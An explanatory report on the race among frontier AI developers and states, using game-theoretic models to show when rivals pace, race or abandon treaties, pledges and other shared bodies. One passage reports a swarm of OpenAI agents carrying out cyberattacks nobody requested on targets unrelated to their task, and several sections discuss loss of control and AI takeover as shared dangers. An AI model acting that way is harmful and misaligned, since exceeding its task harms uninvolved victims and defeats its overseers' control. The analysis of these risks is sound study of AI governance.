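# The race for advantage in frontier AI and the incentive to abandon shared institutions

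## What the race is, what the shared bodies are, and what counts as leaving

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build these systems, and their governments have a stake in who wins. Many of these rivals have also joined, or been invited to join, treaties, organizations, forums or joint pledges that exist to limit a danger they share. In this report, a shared body is any such arrangement. Rivals may stay in one for decades or leave within a few years, and a member that expects the body to fail may do better by leaving first.

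In January 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke on a panel in Davos. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement where they slow down" and the Americans do too. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be "between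 me and Demis", and he was very confident that they could work that out.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a blunter exchange from the same week. Someone asked Hassabis whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure all his competitors would join, and he said, "I think so." By July the view had spread well beyond executives. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

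### Who is racing, and for what

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible regardless of the shared risk, while pacing means developing it slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the best known in China.

For the companies, the most obvious prize is money. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and that it rose as the models became more capable. By September 2026, the company's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also contained a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Who Should Pace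 the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of industry self-regulation, sees "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive was by then calling for a slowdown, was winning it.

Governments care more about military strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the usual fears that an AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets no missiles through. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how real this threat is. James Fearon, a contributor, thinks decoys, randomization and other countermeasures would defeat any such attempt. Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points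 out that it may not matter who is right, since a government that merely believes its rival is close to a disarming strike has a motive to act early.

Another reason to race is the hope of a lead that rivals can never close. If AI systems take over building better ones, each improvement could speed up the next, and a developer a few months ahead might pull away for good. Some writers think whoever first reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could dominate the world. Others think espionage would soon close the gap. US officials mostly talk as if the lead were worth having. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

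It is less clear that China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report an opposing argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is decent evidence of Alibaba's aims but weaker evidence of Beijing's, because the government might tolerate or even encourage such a plan without wanting to race regardless of the consequences.

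### Why rivals share the danger

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing, which affect different parties. If a rival overtakes you, you lose and the rival gains. A war hurts both sides and probably bystanders. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, could hurt everyone, including people in countries that never built any. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and the rival.

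Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast, and he runs a competitor, though he also says that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. The incident does show that the victims of one developer's accident need not be its customers or investors, or even have heard of it.

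The developer that moves faster keeps most of the gain and passes much of the risk on to others. In the Kreps volume, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

### The shared bodies, from treaties to pledges

Shared bodies differ a good deal in how tightly they bind their members. Treaties bind members most tightly, at least on paper. A state that ratifies one takes on duties under international law, and the text often sets a notice period between announcing a departure and its taking effect, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty yet limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps volume, explain that one would be hard to write because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's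 military and economic secrets to check compliance.

International organizations have staff, budgets and sometimes inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, but how much they can demand of members varies. A domestic agency could play a similar role among companies. According to Semafor, Hassabis has proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier developers could coordinate a slowdown.

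Summit declarations, such as the one governments made at Bletchley Park in 2023, are binding only politically. A government that signs one has nothing to ratify and usually nothing to withdraw from. Working arrangements fall between declarations and organizations. One example is the incident-reporting hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

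Company pledges are generally the least binding commitments. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". No Chinese company signed. The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but the signatories police themselves. According to Basu, on the day of signing Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done.

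### Five ways of not cooperating

The simplest way is to refuse to join. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without breaking it.

Exit is an open, declared departure. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The notice was public, so Russia had six months to consider its response.

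A secret violation gives the others no such warning. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and kept running a very large biological weapons programme while a member. The time between a defection and its discovery by the others is called the detection lag, which in this case was many years.

A member can also stay in a body but withhold money or attention from it. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine, but remained a member until the end of 2018.

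A state can also found a rival body. In 2005 the United States and Australia, which had both declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, announced a climate partnership with four Asian countries, without binding targets. Its founders called it a complement to Kyoto, but many critics saw it as a substitute.

Strictly, defection means failing to keep to a joint restraint one has accepted, so only exit and secret violation count. India broke no promise by staying out, and a state can found a second body while following every rule of the first. Those choices, like not paying dues, matter here mostly because of how other members interpret them. Unpaid dues may reflect a budget dispute, or they may mean that a member is already preparing to leave.

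Leaving a company pledge is hard to distinguish from secretly violating it. A company can stop doing what it promised without announcing that it has withdrawn, and outsiders may not notice for months.

### Two games

Whether a shared body can hold together depends heavily on which of two games its members are playing. The invented numbers below show how a single change in the danger turns one game into the other.

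Take two developers, A and B. If both pace, each gets 3. Leaving the danger aside for a moment, a developer that races while the other paces gets 5 and the one left behind gets 1; if both race, each gets 2. Now let *d* be the expected damage to each side once anyone races. It falls on both, because the danger is shared. With *d* = 1 the payoffs are as follows, A's first in each pair:

| | B paces | B races |
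|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing.

Raise the damage to *d* = 3 and change nothing else:

| | B paces | B races |
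|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A prefers to pace if B paces (3 versus 2) and to race if B races (−1 versus −2). This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. If both sides pace or both race, neither gains by changing course alone, so the game has two stable outcomes.

Let *p* measure A's trust in B, as the probability A assigns to B pacing. In the stag hunt above, pacing is worth 5*p* − 2 to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* − 1, so A should pace when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is worth 3*p* and racing 3*p* + 1. Racing is always worth 1 more, so A would race even if it were certain that B would keep its word. More generally, with these payoffs A should pace when *p* is greater than 1/(*d* − 1), which is possible only if *d* is above 2. At *d* = 4,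 the break-even probability is one in three.

Trust can therefore produce cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races. Repeated play can also help, and formal models of racing show when. Inspections are useful in both games. In a stag hunt they reassure each player that the others are cooperating, and in a prisoner's dilemma they catch whoever races so that someone can impose the penalty.

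*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the AI race is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma", because racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that even a self-interested state would prefer to avoid it. Roussel and colleagues are more cautious. In their model, the type of game depends on how bad the players think a loss of control would be, and they judge that the scope for a moratorium is still limited, though growing.

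The remarks at Davos are weak evidence of which game the players are in. Both sides prefer joint pacing to joint racing in either game, so a player in either could say that a slower world would be better. Hassabis's "I think so" is more informative because it answers the question on which the games differ, which is what a player would do if it were sure of the others. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it will pace. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support should be discounted for the same reason, since it is easy to voice.

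The two sides may be playing different games because they estimate the damage differently. If A puts the damage at 3 and B puts it at 1, B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, though it would gladly have kept a bargain. So a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can lead one that doesn't to abandon restraint.

### What makes an institution sink

A sinking institution is a shared body whose members increasingly expect others to leave or stop complying. In the stag hunt above, this means *p* falls. At *p* = 0.6, a member gets 1 on average by pacing and 0.8 by racing, so it stays. At *p* = 0.4, it gets 0 by pacing and 0.2 by racing, so it leaves, even though the danger, the rules and its preference for joint restraint haven't changed. If the others see it leave, their own estimates of *p* drop, which can start a run, a wave of departures in which each member leaves because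 it expects the others to. A member's first-leaver gain is what it wins by defecting before the others do.

A weak body can do little to a member that breaks the rules, but many weak bodies stay afloat. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps military bases and nuclear tests off the continent, had no permanent secretariat for its first four decades, and no member has ever left it. Unpopularity alone doesn't sink a body either, since members can resent the dues and the meetings while fully expecting one another to pay and attend. A pledge that nobody ever expected anyone to keep also isn't sinking, because there was never any confidence in it to lose.

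Each side's expectations depend on the other's. Even if A knows that B has no wish to leave, A may still leave because it thinks B expects it to. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in their model: at middling levels of trust, rational firms could settle into either stopping at once or racing until disaster. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this sort of reason for signing the July statement. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An employee who privately favours pacing therefore adds nothing to common knowledge until the others can see the signature.

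## Models of rivals who share a danger

A developer that can see its rivals speed up can do the same, so a rival that expects this response has a reason not to speed up first. Developers might therefore hold back even without a treaty, inspectors or a pledge. Several economists and philosophers have built models to find out when they would.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to finish the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If losing is as bad as a disaster, capability also ranges from 0 to 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and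 80 percent with five. If all the teams' capabilities are known to everyone, the risk with two teams rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety just far enough to stay ahead.

Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. The harmful information is also about how capable a rival is, not whether it is holding back. The teams choose once and never respond to each other, so the model leaves out reactions that might restrain them.

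### Pacing along a moving safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how rival firms react to each other. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and represents the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time.

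While the frontier is at or below the threshold, nobody is at risk. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up, because its existing systems are too capable for current safety work.

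Each firm's profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α larger than β, so a firm's profit rises with its own capability, falls with its rival's, and rises if both advance equally. Firms discount future profit at a rate *r* and care about a disaster only because of the profit they would lose.

Suppose both firms are level on the threshold and pacing, which here means advancing at speed *g*. If one breaks away at full speed, the other sees it at once and follows, so neither gains a lead. Both firms' profits then grow faster, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but both also face the hazard. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is worth more than pacing, and pacing cannot last.

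A second cutoff applies to a leading firm whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows from 1 to *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but keeps the frontier on the safety line for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

There are three cases, depending on the hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible and the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own), but racing regardless of circumstances is not. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. If the hazard grows with distance, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety line worth the same.

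The width of the middle range is (1 − *g*)β, so it depends on how much one firm's progress hurts the other. If β were zero, the cutoffs would coincide and the firms would have nothing to coordinate. This version has no prisoner's dilemma. Whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, they can sustain it, because neither can get ahead unobserved.

Some numbers help. Let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and let the hazard be a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and 0.9 lies between them. For each dollar of current profit flow, permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and permanent racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both firms would be 16 percent better off pacing, and they may still end up racing. (The time unit here is not a year. A discount rate of 3 means that a dollar one unit from now is worth five cents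 today, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and forecast nothing.)

The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with the same effective hazard in which one firm starts slightly ahead, right on the safety line. If the leader slows down and the rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe for good. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it, while racing is worth 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race.

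The chance to slow down also passes quickly. In the constant-hazard example, two level firms that are more than about 0.06 above the safety line would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up, because waiting means giving up growth while the danger continues. If both firms race, they cover that distance in about an eighth of a time unit.

Patience, greater danger and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Outsiders can probably do most about the speed of safety progress. If *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the cutoffs become 0.95 and 1.9, so a hazard of 0.9 no longer supports pacing at all. Keeping in step with very slow safety work means giving up nearly all growth.

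### How late the news can come

Developers use their newest models in house before release, and rivals may know little about them until release day. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, *L*. A new capability stays hidden for that long. Then the firm deploys it, the rival sees it, and it begins to earn profit and create risk. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else.

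A firm that races in secret now gets a head start. In the example, its profit grows at 1.5 while the rival is still only pacing (α minus β times *g*). Take off the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.9, and the present value of that profit shrinks at 2.4 per unit of time. After discovery both firms race, profit grows at 1, and its present value shrinks at 2.9. But the secret racer keeps the lead it has built, which multiplies its later profit by *e*^(0.5*L*). Adding the two stretches together gives the value of racing in secret:

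*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × *e*^(−2.4*L*)

The value of breaking away is 0.345 with no lag, the same as in an open race, and rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It equals the value of pacing, 0.40, when the lag *L* is about 0.61. Pacing can survive if the lag is shorter than this, but if it is longer, each firm does better by breaking away, so hidden progress brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

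The tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. Keeping the other numbers fixed, the same formula gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

Rivals need to know about each other's progress almost immediately when the danger is moderate, but can manage with very little information when it is extreme. Monitoring therefore matters most when the parties are only half convinced of the danger, and these parties may also be the least willing to accept the burden of it.

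Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting in an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Learning of each other's progress sooner makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

### When a stop is final

The firms in the model above can restart whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin*, which came out two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent. The danger in that version comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

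If each firm can see at once when the other stops, competition can push the frontier no further than a ceiling. This is the capability at which a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival stood still, because the hazard has risen to match the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability. A firm that stops there knows that its rival, left alone, will want to stop too, so neither goes past it. The floor is the capability at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The gap between them depends on the prize. In one example, where capability lowers production costs, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling 0.588, so rivalry adds at most 15 percent. In another, where the firms divide a prize according to who leads and by how much, the formulas give a floor near 1.9 and a ceiling near 3.5.

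A firm may also be slow to learn that its rival has stopped, a separate delay from the detection lag in learning that a rival has raced. In the main example, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive. If it arrives faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first.

Trust matters once each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper bound that falls with the square of the odds each assigns to the other being rational.

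Faster news might seem bound to help, but it can first do harm. Suppose each firm thinks the odds that its rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, or about 8 percent. With the paper's example values, the choices open to a firm are worth this much per unit of current profit:

| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop together on an agreed date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope | Race forever |
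|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for confirmation means racing through a long and dangerous stretch, so it prefers to stop on the agreed date. At a delay of 1.0, waiting adds little risk. Each firm would rather let the date pass and see whether the other stops, so neither does. Stopping first is still no better than racing forever, because the rival would race on for too long before finding out. It becomes better only when the delay falls below about 0.56. At delays between about 0.56 and 2.3, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium.

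The level of trust in this example is unrealistically low because a joint stop is worth 10, endless racing 1.18 and stopping alone 0.74, so a firm risks little by stopping and could gain a lot. The same reversal would need more trust if the danger were milder. At these odds, the upper limit on the risk that two rational firms race forever is about 30 percent, even with instant news. Still, the mechanism looks general enough to worry anyone planning a simultaneous pause, because an inspector who reports fairly quickly may tempt each side to wait for the first report.

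Fudenberg and Koh point out that the results would change under two other assumptions. If firms can restart after stopping, which seems closer to the position of a company that halts a training run, the threat of restarting can support an early stop, as it does in their later model. If stopping leaves the accumulated risk in place, only growth in the risk deters firms, however high the risk already is. A higher level of background risk then makes firms race for longer, because firms that already face a serious chance of ruin have less future profit to protect.

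### Four worlds for two states

For states, unlike firms, losing may mean subordination. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If the winner paused, its AI is safe, but if it raced, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both states. When the AI is safe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing is no worse than winning) to 1 (winner takes all). *C* is the harm from losing control, on the same scale. The model also includes how far one state is ahead and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to succeed.

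Four "worlds" come out of this. In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to, which makes it a stag hunt. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. For two equally capable states, the formulas put the boundaries here:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
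| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether a sprint would succeed, moves states away from Preemption. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly replace an inspection regime, if the other side believed it. Roussel and colleagues put most of their hope in *C*, because they think leaders' estimates of it are rising.

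By these figures, the threshold for getting out of Preemption is fairly low. Even in the first row, a government need only think that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put *C* far higher than that.

A lead changes what each state chooses. In the first row's setting, an advantage of 0.2 lets the leader win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Below a *C* of about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard races because recklessness is its only chance. Above 3.6, both pause. The Trust world no longer occurs, and the remaining obstacle is the laggard's incentive to race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firm behind likewise races until it has caught up, even when both firms mean to pace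 afterwards.

These boundaries are uncertain. They depend on the 15 percent figure, which comes from surveys of AI researchers and, in the model, sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it. Lowering it to 5 percent shrinks the Trust range in the first row to between 2.9 and 5.2, partly because racing becomes safer and partly because it becomes less effective. A real government might face one change without the other.

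### The rival who races anyway

Some writers go further and argue that racing defeats its own purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise it in three steps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work.) One player's payoffs go like this:

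| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on making AI follow human intentions would address only the first directly. Racing also hampers that work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next.

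It seems doubtful that the winner of the race could dominate its rivals, because that would require a large lead, which a rival could close by espionage or prevent by sabotaging the leader's data centres. Runaway self-improvement by an AI system might create a big enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting system.

Only the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, turns the game into a stag hunt. In the third row, racing alone still has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and racing is still better against a rival that races, so a player never does worse by racing than by holding back. Much of the rise from 3 to 5 depends on joint safety research, verification and enforcement, which the rivals would first have to set up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter. Even so, their argument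 supports building a shared body more than it supports expecting restraint without one.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, grants the advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. But then a rival about to lose the race faces a threat to its survival and has reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberweapons or limited strikes that it hopes to contain. A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not grasp the stakes or thought they might win themselves, or if it could hide an enormous project. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it if it escaped control.

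One objection is that the rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then already exist, and joining the race would add a little to it while making the rival's domination much less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection themselves and decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless. They answer that no country is in that position, since a country that races gives its opponents a reason to race too and could bring about the race it fears. They also judged in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between laboratories and countries, and the many models that anyone could download. That judgment may have been fair for governments, but it fits the companies much less well, as Amodei's remarks at Davos suggest.

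The strength of the reply "they will race anyway" depends on who makes it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard comes from the frontier, so a firm in second place cannot reduce it by slowing down, and it loses by holding back if the leader is bound to race. A leader does reduce the hazard by slowing down, at least until the other firm catches up, and if the danger is great enough, the leader is better off slowing down even against a rival that never stops. The reply is therefore a weaker excuse for the United States, if it is ahead, than for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than defeat, which would count against racing even when the rival is committed to it, but they leave this out of their payoffs.

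A state can also restrain a rival without an institution by threatening its data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence in which any state that rushes to build superintelligence can expect sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about the proposal. If data centres become too well defended to sabotage, missiles will be the only remaining threat. The restraint would also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without giant data centres.

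### More players, unknown risks and unequal danger

All of these models except that of Armstrong and colleagues have two players. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more, provided that every firm sees immediately when another stops, because the last firm left will want to stop and the others can work backwards from that. Trust becomes harder to rely on as the number of players grows. The previous section named seven leading developers. If one of them is 90 percent sure that each of the other six will pace, and their choices are independent, it should put the chance that all six pace at 53 percent. Their choices are surely not independent, which could raise or lower that chance, since one company's restraint may reassure the rest but its departure may lead others to follow. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

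The model also assumes that the players know how dangerous the technology is, although nobody does. In the worked example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 wants to race even if its rival would pace forever, while a leader that puts it at 1.1 would slow down even if its rival never did. Those estimates differ by less than a factor of three, and two careful laboratories could easily disagree by more than that after reading the same evidence. The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is also a guess. Advocates of racing think that safety researchers need frontier systems to study and work with, so slower development would also slow safety research. If they are right, a firm that paces also delays reaching the threshold it is waiting for, and the model overstates what pacing achieves.

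Finally, the model assumes that a disaster hits everyone alike. Firms in the model count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if they also cared about harm to the public. But the model can also make pacing look easier to support than it is. Suppose one of the two firms expects to survive half of all disasters with its business intact, because the damage falls on other people or because the government would rescue it. For that firm the hazard is effectively 0.45 rather than 0.9, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Racing forever is then worth about 0.41 to it and pacing 0.40, so it races even with no detection lag, and the more exposed firm cannot sustain pacing alone.

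## Models of why it can pay to leave first

Members of an agreement that already works have something to lose by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reduce the choice to one inequality, for two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 is the value each side gets if both keep complying. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a government with a U(W) of 2 thinks winning would be twice as good as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in disaster for both sides, for instance through loss of control or a war. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. The left-hand side is the expected value of defecting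 first, and a state should keep complying if this is less than 1.

When one side defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out. If it finds out at once, the two race from level positions and the defector's chance of winning is about one half. If discovery takes longer, the defector gains a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so a state gains from defecting only if it puts its chance of winning above 1/1.35, or 74 percent. The 0.1 is based on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because the survey also covered futures in which countries coordinate. The 1.5 is more of a guess. A state that valued territory and resources in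 proportion to their quantity might have a U(W) from 2 to 10, while one content with what it has would be near 1. Raising U(W) to 2 lowers the threshold to 56 percent, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 37 percent, at which point even instant detection would not hold the agreement together.

The paper also gives a level of danger above which nobody would defect, however good the odds of winning, but its formula contains an error. It puts the level at 1/U(W), whereas setting P(W|D) to 1 in the stability condition gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct level is 33 percent and the paper's is 67 percent, so the agreement is safer than the paper implies. When U(W) is 3, the correct level is 67 percent and the paper's is 33 percent, so a government relying on the printed formula could trust an agreement that it shouldn't. The error does not affect the 0.74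 figure.

The condition describes secret violation. When a state announces its exit, the other members know at once, so by the same reasoning its odds should be close to even, unless it prepared in secret beforehand. Most of the gain from leaving first therefore goes to members that cheat before they leave, or that cheat and never leave.

### When the other side may go first

Aarne and Petrie compare defection with an agreement that lasts. In a failing institution the agreement may not last, and extending their condition to that case requires one more probability. (The extension and the results below are not theirs.) Let *q* be the chance that the other side will defect first if you don't. If you stay and the other side doesn't defect, your payoff is 1. If it does defect, you go second and your payoff is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D)).

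If the values stay the same and whoever goes first wins 60 percent of the time, going first is worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81 and going second is worth 1.35 × 0.4 = 0.54. Staying is worth 1 − 0.46*q* on average, which falls below 0.81 once *q* exceeds about 0.41. Above that point, the member prefers to go first because the risk of getting only 0.54 is too high, even though its 0.6 chance of winning is well below the 0.74 limit.

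If faster detection cuts the first leaver's odds to 0.52, going first is worth 0.70 and going second 0.65, and leaving is worthwhile only once *q* exceeds about 0.85. At even odds, the order makes no difference, and leaving is worthwhile only if the other side is certain to leave.

These figures assume that a member that decides to leave will get out first. If both members might leave in the same week and then race from equal positions, the thresholds rise to about 0.58 and 0.92. The thresholds would fall if losing safely is better than disaster, which it presumably is, since most governments would rather submit to a rival than see everyone die. If a safe loss is worth 0.3, the 0.41 threshold falls to 0.28. Aarne and Petrie admit that assigning zero value to losing makes defection look less tempting than it may be.

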